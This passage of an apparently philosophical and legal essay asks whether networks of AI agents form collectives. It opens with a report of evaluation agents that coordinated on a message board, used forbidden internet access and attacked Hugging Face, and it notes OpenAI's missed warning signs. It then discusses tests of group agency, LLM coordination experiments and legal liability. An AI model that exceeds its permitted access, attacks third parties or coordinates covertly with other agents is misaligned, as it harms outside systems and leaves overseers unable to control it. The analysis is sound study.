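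In other cases, agents did replace one another. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, and that second agent became a major organiser. Two agents invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, and Wijk and colleagues think the second did not copy the first. After 13 July, a later wave of agents found the board and adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had introduced.

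OpenAI had also unintentionally erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the underlying service in early July. New agents were exchanging messages again within about two days. The old messages were gone, but OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board. Someone who thinks a collective continues only if messages pass from old members to new ones will say that this was a new collective, and someone who accepts training as a link may say that it was the same one. They can agree on everything that happened, so their disagreement is about words. Under either description, erasing the messages did not stop agents from communicating again.

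### Was there a leader?

The most conspicuous organiser called itself PHASEONE[big]. (The brackets replace part of the name that OpenAI withheld.) While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of thirty agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it, often through other agents. But several other agents were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, and only 25 of the 100 attackers in the table joined at least partly because of an assignment. Agents often obeyed a request to wait, but OpenAI quotes one complaining that another had ignored its requests to pause.

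Several agents were leaders in the sense that they organised much of the work, but there seems to have been no agent whose decisions settled what all the others did. Once we choose a meaning of "leader", we can mostly answer from the messages whether the attack had one. It is still unclear whether the attack would have happened without the organising work of the first days.

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that leadership here was "a function produced within the interaction network, not a single source of authority". He calls the collective "the Board" to distinguish it from the service on which the agents left their messages. He gives four reasons to treat it as an entity:

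- Nobody designed it.
- Its conventions and projects outlasted individual agents.
- It was one thing with different roles inside it.
- Agents treated what it prescribed as a reason to act.

Grinbaum says this is less than a group agent but more than a sum of individuals. On his account, agents together produced an order that then constrained individual agents as something already in place. He compares it to a queue, which exists only because people stand in it but still determines when each of them is served.

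Almost all of this can be restated in the plural, as claims about the agents. Earlier agents posted assignments and conventions, later agents found them there, and many cited them as reasons for what they did. Only the claim that the Board was one thing cannot be restated this way, and Grinbaum says his argument does not need the Board to be irreducible to the agents. So a nihilist can accept his account of how the agents behaved.

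She still needs the word "collective" in her story, because agents used it in their own reasoning. She has to report that one of them wrote about obeying the collective, just as a historian who does not believe in a god reports that people obeyed one. An agent's belief in a collective can affect what it does even if no collective exists.

The title of Grinbaum's paper refers to a story in the ancient Book of Enoch. Two hundred angels plan a forbidden act, and they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon because their leader fears that the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone. Grinbaum found no such oath among the agents. He uses "Hermon moment" for the way people retell a gradual process as if it had begun with a single founding act. For example, someone might say that the collective was born with the first message on the main board, though that message was only a request for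 help and agents had already set up a less popular board about five hours earlier.

Grinbaum thinks people need such stories, because nobody can take in 70,000 messages. In these stories, "these agents did these things" becomes "the collective did this". He warns that people may then single out a conspicuous organiser for blame, or blame the collective and give less attention to the humans who designed, deployed and supervised the agents.

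### Who answers for it?

Neither version of the story makes anyone responsible just by its grammar. Grinbaum doubts that the Board could answer for anything, because its membership kept changing, it had no unified decision procedure, and no institution could hold it to account. A parliament does better on the last two points. The individual agents are not promising candidates for responsibility either, since their runs have ended.

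Both versions include choices made by people at OpenAI. In late May, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had understood what the agents' messages meant. The company had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers, and it was not running its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says the current form of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

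OpenAI writes in its summary that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it published on the same day, it writes that they "could have" done so. The choice of word matters here because only "should" amounts to admitting a failing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

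Outsiders could check little of this. Fortune (2026) noted in August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the period as 26 June to 13 July but say nearly all their material dates from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training.

Even a complete record would not settle how much blame OpenAI deserves. Two people who agree about every alert may disagree about how much caution a company owes others when it tests dangerous abilities. They would still disagree if they both stopped saying "swarm", and, as Hirsch says of questions of value, they could not settle the dispute by appealing to ordinary English.

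### Twelve hundred members or seven hundred?

The two figures usually given for the size of the collective, if there was one, come from different methods. A text search for agents that had been in contact with the main board found 1,196 transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol then read the transcripts and counted as attackers the agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems or clearly helped the attack, for example by searching for exposed credentials. It counted about 700, some of which may have taken part only briefly.

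A Reuters headline that Grinbaum cites described a "700-Strong Swarm", while he himself starts from the 1,200 agents that used the board. For a universalist, the two figures don't conflict, because the 1,200 make up one object and the 700 make up another. A nihilist can say that 1,200 agents used the board and 700 attacked. Neither can tell from the messages which group is really "the collective".

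The answer depends on a rule for membership, and the rule should suit the question being asked. A security team looking for agents that could have received stolen credentials through the board should start with the 1,200. Investigators looking for agents that took part in the attack need the 700. The agents that read the board and refused to join are members under the first rule but not the second. A rule should also specify a time, because the number of members at any one time was smaller than either total. Three hours after the first message on the main board, only 53 agents had posted there.

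If the collective was a group agent, its membership would not be up to us in the same way. Its members would be the agents whose contributions shaped its goals or helped to carry them out. Agents that never touched Hugging Face might still belong, for instance if they had built tools the attackers relied on. To find out, researchers would have to remove those agents and see whether the others behaved differently.

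## Simulated countries that vote: testing for a goal the group has as a group

Researchers can't rerun the July attack with other agents or goals, but in a simulation they can change what the members of a group want and see how the group responds. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond base a test of group agency on such changes.

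The test uses two models of the group. The detailed model contains every member, with its goal and its way of acting. The simple model replaces the group with one agent that has one goal. Researchers then change something, such as the members' preferences, and compare what happens in the two models. If the simple model gives the right result for every such change, the group counts as a collective agent. Fitting what the group has already done isn't enough, because many different models could do that.

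To compare the models, we need a dictionary between them. One part of it, τ, translates outcomes, so that "the coder and the tester released the page" becomes "the team released the page". The other part, ω, translates changes. Let D(y) be the outcome in the detailed model after a change y, and S(z) the outcome in the simple model after a change z. The test requires that

τ(D(y)) = S(ω(y))

for every change y that the dictionary covers. We should get the same answer whether we translate before or after letting the agents respond. If outcomes are a matter of chance, the two sides are probability distributions.

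In this framework, an agent is anything that acts in the way that best serves a given goal, whatever the rest of the model is like.

### An actor that never looks at the reward

Many programs that learn from rewards have two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only aim is to predict accurately. The actor aims only at a high prediction, so it picks the action that the critic rates best, and neither part aims at the reward itself.

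Suppose action A leads to state 1 in 30% of cases and action B in 80%. Otherwise the program ends up in state 0. At first, a reward follows state 0 in 10% of cases and state 1 in 90%. Then an engineer swaps the two reward probabilities.

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction for A | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 |
| Critic's prediction for B | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 |
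| Actor's choice | B | A |
| Choice of a single agent that wants the reward | B | A |

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the last two rows agree whatever the probabilities are, so the actor and the critic together count as one agent that aims at the reward. This explains how the whole program can clearly try to influence the state even though a standard way of reading incentives off a diagram suggests that neither part has any reason to.

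The simple model has no critic, so the dictionary doesn't cover changes to the critic. If the engineer froze the critic's predictions before the swap, the actor would keep choosing B, while a single agent that wanted the reward would switch to A. So the pair has the goal only with respect to some changes.

Two agents can also share a goal without forming a single agent that has it. Suppose the coder and the tester both want a high team score. The score is 2 if both use a new file format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if they differ. If both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they may keep using it. A single agent in control of both would always choose the new format. The one-agent model therefore rules out something that can happen, and the pair fails the test. They would pass if each chose assuming the other would adapt. So even if nearly all the attackers in July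 wanted to understand the scorer, it doesn't follow that they formed a single agent that wanted to.

### Goals that rule nothing out

If we allow any goal at all, everything is an agent. A stone, for example, always does as well as it could at a goal that every possible outcome satisfies equally. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this description makes no false predictions only because it makes no informative ones. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose way of acting differs between at least two possible surroundings, which excludes the stone.

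This definition is weaker than its name suggests, because it requires the agent's way of acting to change but does not require the goal to explain the change. A program that switched tactics for no good reason whenever its surroundings changed would still qualify, since all its tactics would serve the empty goal equally well. The claim that a group is an agent is informative only if it names a goal that the group could fail to pursue.

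The paper also proves a proposition about when a group cannot be a non-trivial agent. It assumes that the simple model passes the test and that every change in it corresponds to some change in the detailed model. It has two further conditions:

- Each member has a fixed rule for turning what it observes into what it does, and keeps this rule whatever happens around it.
- The dictionary never translates two different observations into the same one.

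If no member's rule ever changes, their combined rule can't change either. The condition on observations keeps the group from seeming to change when it hasn't. Suppose three testers always accept short files and reject long ones. If the simple model records only that a file arrived, the testers will seem to become stricter whenever people send longer files.

The proposition is harder to apply to language models. After training, a model gives the same replies with the same probabilities whenever it reads the same text. Its rule is therefore fixed if we count all the text it reads as observation, but it changes with new instructions if we count those as a change in its surroundings. Whether the proposition applies depends partly on which description the researcher chooses.

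### Five countries and a thousand citizens

The simulation contains five countries with between 99 and 412 citizens each, 1,000 in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen gains from her own country's pollution, up to a point, and loses from the world's total. If q is her country's pollution and Q is the total, her utility (a number that measures how well an outcome suits her) is

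a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers lowered a for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new outcome on the assumption that every citizen responds in the best way to all the others.

In the simple model, each country is a single agent with a utility of the same form and its own values A, B and D. Such a country chooses

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

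so if D is positive, it pollutes less when the others pollute more. A neural network learned from 1,000 altered sets of preferences which value of A/B to give each country, and the researchers tested its predictions on 500 further sets.

They did this for three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences and the country adopts the level that maximizes the sum of the reported utilities. Citizens also make or receive payments that depend on how their reports affect others, so each citizen's best strategy is to report honestly. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens favour. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen chosen at random decides.

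The table gives the average error, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the outcome that would have occurred if nobody's preferences had changed. For the random dictator, it uses the average over many draws.

| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
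| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The result for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule follows mathematically. The citizens' utilities add up to a utility of exactly the form that the simple model gives a country, with A equal to the sum of the citizens' values of a, and likewise for B and D. The small remaining error comes from having to learn A/B from examples.

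Median voting is more informative because no formula gives the outcome in advance. The citizen whose preferred level is in the middle is an agent with a utility of the right form, which may explain the good fit. The fit need not be perfect, since changing people's preferences can put a different citizen in the middle.

The random dictator model did worse than the baseline, even though the researchers had helped it by supplying a value of D/B based on the average citizen.

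But the test was easier to pass than it looks. The network could choose a new A/B for each country every time preferences changed, and it could use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to do so. Rearranging the formula gives

A/B = 2q + 2(D/B)·Q

So for any pollution levels, some values of A/B would lead five goal-directed countries to choose exactly those levels. A voting rule that served nobody's interests would also have passed the test, as long as the network could learn how the rule's results depended on preferences.

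The random dictator rule may then have failed because nobody can predict from the citizens' preferences who will win the draw, and not because the countries had no goals. Once the draw is over, each country behaves exactly like one agent, the citizen who won. A stricter test would let a country's A/B depend only on its own citizens, or would test kinds of change that were not used to fit the model. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and think any further limits on the dictionary should depend on the application.

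### Measuring coordination in groups of language models

The paper only sketches how to apply its test to language models, but other researchers have measured how well groups of these models coordinate. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl 2025) reports an experiment in which 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents played a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know one another's guesses or the size of the group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all correct their guesses in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they have to behave differently from one another.

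A third of the groups received plain instructions. In another third, each agent also received a persona with a job and a personality. In the remaining groups, agents received personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

Riedl used several measures. One asks whether the group's error in one round tells us more about its error in the next than the members' separate guesses do:

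I(group's error now; its next error) − the sum over all agents of I(agent's guess now; group's next error)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information of X and Y, the amount by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y. After corrections for bias, the typical score was above zero under all three prompts. However, only about 3.5% of the groups had individually significant scores at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce, so the evidence depends on pooling the groups.

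Another measure showed a clearer difference between the prompts. The combined guesses of three agents gave almost no information about the group's next error under the first two prompts, but a significant amount when the agents had been told to think about one another. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn "mere aggregates" into "higher-order collectives". But the groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts, and a third agent added almost no information beyond what the most informative pair already gave.

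The July attack prompted a different experiment. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for notes. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four shared it, and no prompt mentioned other agents. Two of the agents each held half of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add the digits of 861298 (34) and another those of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product, 1,326, which neither could work out without the other's result.

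With GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the right product in 48 of 50 runs. A second researcher rebuilt the program independently, used the same prompts and got 50 out of 50. The team then made two changes in both versions:

- When each agent had a private store, joint success fell from 49 and 47 runs out of 50 to none.
- When the prompt no longer told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of runs in which an agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1.

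With Claude Sonnet 5, agents read one another's entries in only 2 of 50 runs, mainly because they seldom stored their results. They could use a partner's result when one was available, since both agents succeeded in 48 of 50 runs when the researchers put that result in the store beforehand.

We can apply the causal test to the GPT-6 Astra pair. A single agent that held both numbers and wanted the product would multiply them, with or without a reminder to check its workspace. The one-agent model therefore fits only the runs with the reminder. The agents' almost perfect coordination is not evidence that the pair had a goal of its own.

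In other experiments, researchers predicted a group's behavior from its members' individual behavior alone. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. They measured one agent's response to each situation 200 times, then replaced the agents with random draws that had the same probabilities. The draws closely reproduced how far the posts spread, but only if the measurements included the number of contacts as well as the fraction who had shared. Agents almost never shared a post that 2 of 10 contacts had shared, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability of sharing was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

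In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the members' individual behavior explains a team's result even more simply. One team of ten succeeded only if all ten agents acted correctly, and each did so about 96% of the time. If their errors were independent, the team should have succeeded in 0.96¹⁰ = 66.5% of trials, and it succeeded in 68.9%.

### What the nihilist can accept

A nihilist can accept all of these results. She already talks about several agents that store numbers, read them and share posts. In the simulation, the pollution level that the simple model assigns to a country is the number the citizens' votes produce, so she doesn't have to posit anything beyond the citizens that has this level. She can say that under median voting the citizens' joint choices change much as one voter's would. She needs mathematical functions to say that there is a dictionary between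 the two models, but Hirsch's translations already assumed that she accepts sets.

She may sometimes have to use the simple model because she has no other. Jørgensen and colleagues recommend it for cases where the detailed model is a black box or takes too long to calculate. On List's view, she would then have a provisional reason to believe the group has goals. She can reply that people use statistics about the average family without believing such a family exists. That reply is convincing in the simulation, where the detailed model is available and gives the right answer by definition.

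The simulation also shows that settling the question of composition wouldn't settle the question of agency. The citizens were the same 1,000 people under all three voting rules. A universalist will say that each country existed under every rule, and a nihilist will say that only the citizens did. But the one-agent model predicted well under two rules and badly under the third.

### Is it only a way of speaking?

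Whether we call a group an agent depends partly on what kind of rationality we require, which changes we try, and how much error we tolerate. The coder and the tester fail by one standard of rationality and pass by another.

Even measuring coordination involves a convention. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that the information two agents carry about an outcome has four parts: what both provide, what only the first provides, what only the second provides, and what they provide only jointly, which is called synergy. There are three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers must define one before they can calculate the rest. Some of the proposed requirements for this definition are incompatible, and Riedl and Rosas conclude that no definition is best for every purpose. Two researchers using different definitions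 could therefore find different amounts of synergy in the same log.

But once a researcher has made these choices, the results don't depend on what she calls the countries. The model of the random dictator countries had an error of 5.077 against a baseline of 4.645, and calling the countries agents would not reduce it. Someone could still defend the claim that they are agents by saying that each country has a goal that chance picks anew at every vote. That might correctly predict how widely the outcomes vary, but it is a different claim from saying that each country has a lasting goal. A diplomat who believes that a country has a lasting goal will expect it to want roughly the same thing after the next vote, and one who believes that chance picks the goal will not, even if neither of them uses the word "agent".

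The formula for A/B shows how the claim that the group is an agent could become a mere convention. If we may choose a new goal for the group after each result, no result can count against the claim, and we can't use it to predict what the group will do. So we have to name the goal and settle the dictionary before we change anything.

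## A company and an unregistered network of agents: choosing the words

Experiments can show whether a group has the goal we ascribe to it, but not whether lawmakers should write the term "AI collective" into a law, because ordinary use has not settled when that term applies. Lawmakers settled this for companies long ago. A company comes to exist once its founders have filed the right papers and paid the fees. On Thomasson's view nothing more is needed, since these are the conditions for applying the word "company".

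Suppose three firms each run four AI agents that buy goods online. The twelve agents start exchanging messages about prices, and one afternoon they all send requests to the same shop, whose website fails. Unlike a company, this network began without any official act, and no register lists its members.

A company exists for as long as it stays on the register, even if it has no staff and no business. The twelve agents could cooperate closely for years without any formal declaration, so an easy argument that their network exists has to start from how they interact. Somebody first has to decide how much interaction is enough to make a network.

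### What the concept is for

Thomasson recommends that we ask what we want the concept of a social group for before we ask what social groups are. Philosophers have defined the term in ways that seem to conflict, but she thinks that the definitions serve different purposes:

- Some help us to hold groups responsible. Gilbert's definition, which requires an open commitment to a shared goal, picks out groups to which we can plausibly ascribe intentions.
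- Some help social scientists to explain and predict. John Greenwood defines social groups as populations bound by shared social forms of thought, emotion and behaviour. Such a concept might help to explain where people settle or how income is distributed.
- Some help us to find and correct injustice. Sally Haslanger defines racialised groups by how society privileges or subordinates their members on the basis of real or imagined bodily features. The members need not share any intention or way of thinking.

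Gilbert's definition leaves out races and families. This does no harm if she wants to know which groups can bear responsibility, though it would be a mistake if she were trying to describe everything we call a group. How we should group the agents in our network also depends on our purpose. An engineer who wants to predict the next website failure should group together all the agents whose messages affect one another. A court that wants someone to pay for the last failure may need a different group.

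Thomasson also thinks that concepts of particular groups, such as clubs, courts and races, all mark norms about how people should act. These norms may cover how members should behave, which roles different members have, or how outsiders should treat them. Left-handed people do not form a social group in her society today, but they might have formed one in a society that took left-handedness as a sign of being in league with the devil.

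A company typically has norms of all three kinds. The network may have conventions among its agents, but outsiders have no rules for dealing with it, so it resembles a secret society. Thomasson writes about groups of people, so this extends her account. A law that treated the network as one party would supply the missing rules and change how people must deal with the network, so we can't judge the law only by whether it describes the agents correctly.

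### Arguing about a word by using it

Suppose the shop's lawyer says "The network did this", and a lawyer for one of the firms replies "There is no network, only twelve programs". Both have read the same log. They may be arguing over whether to use the word "network" in law, even though they seem to disagree about what exists.

The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call such an argument a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers use a word to argue about how it should be used. One of their examples is a debate on sports radio over whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of all time. Both sides know what the horse did, but one side wants to keep the word "athlete" for humans. The choice matters because people honour and reward athletes.

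Another example is the dispute over whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker may be using the United States Justice Department's definition and the other the United Nations definition, so that what each says is true by his own definition. Unlike the argument over the man and the squirrel, this dispute does not end when the speakers notice that they mean different things, because they still disagree about how interrogators may treat prisoners.

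People can also negotiate over the cutoff for applying a word. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett include disputes over how to make vague terms precise among these negotiations. An argument over whether agents need 480 or 520 messages an hour to count as a collective could be one such dispute.

Thomasson (2016) applies the idea to philosophy in *Metaphysical Disputes and Metalinguistic Negotiation*. She thinks it develops Carnap's suggestion that people who ask whether some kind of thing is real may be facing a practical choice about what language to use. For example, someone who denies that anyone has free will may be urging us to stop using the word "free" to justify blame and harsh punishment.

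Thomasson thinks people argue in this way, instead of openly recommending a use of the word, because others can more easily ignore a recommendation than a discovery. A judge who rules that some group is not a religion may in effect be proposing that the law should not treat it as one, but the ruling carries more authority if it sounds like a statement of fact. The firm's lawyer may be doing the same when he says that there is no network.

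Thomasson doesn't think every dispute about existence fits this description. She finds it hard to apply to tables, because nihilists don't object to the purposes the word "table" serves, and they even offer a substitute, "particles arranged tablewise", that serves some of them. The universalist and the nihilist who argue over our planner, coder and tester are in much the same position. Neither wants the developer to do anything differently, so it isn't clear what they would be negotiating about.

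Many metaphysicians would also deny that they are recommending ways to talk. Thomasson replies that we should judge people's intentions more by what they do than by what they say, and that metaphysicians often defend their theories as simple and useful. *That's not the issue* argues against such lightweight readings of disputes about what exists. The two lawyers are an easier case, since a client's money depends on which of them wins.

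### One party or several?

To see what the lawyers' choice would change, suppose that the shop's website fails whenever eight or more agents send requests at once, and that all twelve did. The shop lost $120,000. Suppose too that the law requires a report of any incident in which one party caused at least $50,000 of damage. Lawmakers could choose among three rules:

| Rule | Who pays the shop | Who must obey an order to stop | Incidents reported |
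|---|---|---|---|
| The network is one party | The network, which has no money | The network, which has nobody to receive the order | One, if somebody has a duty to file the report |
| Each firm answers for the difference its own agents made | Nobody | Each firm, for its own four agents | None |
| The firms answer together for what their agents did together | All three firms | All three firms, for all twelve agents | One |

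The second rule does not help the shop, because no single firm's four agents were needed to bring the website down. The other eight would have done it without them. Even if we divide the damage equally, each firm caused only $40,000 of it, so none has to file a report. An order against one firm would not help either, because the other eight agents could bring the website down again.

List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) describes this problem for voters. If a motion passes by a wide margin, no single voter changed the result, so a rule that holds people responsible only for the difference they made would excuse everyone. He mentions a subtler test, on which a contribution counts if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that would have been sufficient for the result. Any two firms' agents were enough to bring down the website, and both firms' agents were necessary in each such pair,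 so all three firms contributed by this test.

The third rule can use that test to make the firms pay. It counts the damage once and adds no fourth party to the three firms. A nihilist could draft this rule, because it needs only a plural description of what the agents did together.

Treating the network as one party has advantages in other circumstances. An order against the network would cover a fourth firm's agents if they joined next month, but an order against the three firms would not. If thousands of people owned the agents, most of them anonymously, the shop might never find the owners. Lawmakers could then make every owner pay into a fund in the network's name, though the money would still come from the owners.

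Lawmakers can also use different concepts for different rules. A safety agency looking for patterns could count the network as one source of damage, while the courts kept looking for the firms behind it. The agency and the courts would not contradict each other, for the same reason that Gilbert and Haslanger do not.

### Legal personality

The first rule would probably require the law to treat the network as a legal person, something that can hold its own rights and duties. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes this status from legal agency, the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. A newborn, for example, is a legal person but can't sign a contract.

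Fourie classifies agency by whether it is legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A corporation's legal agency is collective and non-human, since the law ascribes it to the corporation itself, and he calls it conventional. He calls the legal agency of a non-human individual, such as an animal or an AI system, controversial.

Our network is also collective and non-human, so its legal agency would fall under the same heading as a corporation's. The idea is still unconventional, because corporations are familiar legal agents thanks to laws on how to form them, who may act for them and what they own, and no such laws exist for our network. The typology classifies kinds of agency, so we can't use it to decide whether a particular network has legal agency.

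Fourie suggests that we might consider legal agency for sufficiently capable AI systems when nobody can adequately trace what they do to a particular human decision. He wants this to add to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers, not replace it. He leaves open how such a system could bear duties and what should happen when it breaks the rules. But victims can still be compensated when nobody can trace the harm to a human decision. Many legal systems, for example, make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful.

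In 2024 Utah passed a law that forbids its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence. The law also covers bodies of water, plants and the weather. It gives us no more reason to think that Utah has no networks of agents than to think that it has no lakes. Our first rule would probably conflict with such a law, but the third would not, because its only parties are the firms.

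List distinguishes rights that something has because it matters in itself from rights that we grant because they are useful. He holds that groups have no rights of the first kind, because they are not conscious. A company needs the right to own property and make contracts to do its work, and the law can grant these rights because, by and large, society benefits. On this view, lawmakers should make a network of agents a legal person only if that would benefit people, and perhaps animals.

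### Do good reasons make the question deep?

In our example, the third rule was better than the second for reasons that almost anyone would accept. One could object that a question with a better and a worse answer isn't shallow, and that deflationists are therefore wrong to call the network's existence a matter of words.

Thomasson discusses a version of this objection. Metaphysicians who accept that we should ask which concepts to use typically add that the standards for choosing come from metaphysics. They might say that we should adopt only concepts that refer to something. This standard can't help anyone who accepts Thomasson's rule for "exists", because whether "AI collective" refers to anything depends on the conditions we have yet to choose. But her opponents reject that rule.

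Metalinguistic negotiation does not decide the matter in Thomasson's favour either. As she acknowledges, Plunkett thinks it is compatible with the view that mind-independent facts, or the real structure of the world, determine which concepts we should use. If Sider is right that one language describes the world best, two people could negotiate over a word and one of them could still be right because of what exists.

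However, the reasons in our example don't concern composition. The shop should recover its loss, an order to stop should work, and the safety agency should hear about the damage. These reasons are equally good whether or not the twelve agents make up a further thing. They do depend on facts about the agents, such as that any eight could bring the website down, and about the firms, such as whether a threat of liability would make them more careful.

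The objection is right that the choice can be hard and important. Marques argues that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values, and that a full account of such disputes needs stronger commitments about the nature of norms. If there is a right answer about who ought to bear the shop's loss, lawmakers can't change it by choosing different words. In that case the deep question is about fairness, and Hirsch also exempts such questions from his claim that disputes are verbal.

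Consciousness could change this. If a network could suffer, we would have a reason to protect it for its own sake, and a definition that left it out would be wrong, however convenient. List thinks that organisations of people lack the dense internal feedback that seems to accompany consciousness in the brain, though he cites Eric Schwitzgebel's contrary argument that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Deciding how to use the word "network" would not tell us which of them is right.

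### What registration cannot supply

Suppose lawmakers adopt the first rule and somebody registers the network. There is now a legal person that the shop can sue. But registration makes no difference to whether the network has goals. A company with no staff, for example, has no goals even if it is registered.

List holds that a group is fit to be held responsible only if, besides having goals, it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and be guided by those judgments. It must also have access to the information it needs to judge them, and control over what it does. He thinks a well-organised company can meet these conditions, because its procedures allow it to gather information, weigh an objection and stop a plan. The twelve agents have no such procedures. Each can refuse a request, but they have no way to make a decision together that binds all twelve.

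Wanting someone to blame is not a reason to think otherwise. List gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company had been extremely careless about safety, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List believes that some groups can bear responsibility, but points out that this doesn't follow from such cases, as some people think. It may just be an unfortunate fact that blame sometimes falls short of harm, as it does when pedestrians are injured in a stampede that nobody could have foreseen.

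His remedy is to change the groups by requiring a powerful group agent to show, before it receives its charter or licence, that it has procedures that make it fit to be held responsible. A ferry company without such procedures could not run ferries. The three firms might have to give the agents in our network a way to assess a joint plan, hear complaints from outsiders and call the plan off. If the network then met List's conditions, it would do so because of what the firms had built.

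A law that let the firms register the network without building anything would be worse than having no register. The shop could win its case against a party that had no money and could not change its behaviour, and the firms would have a strong incentive to let that party take the blame.
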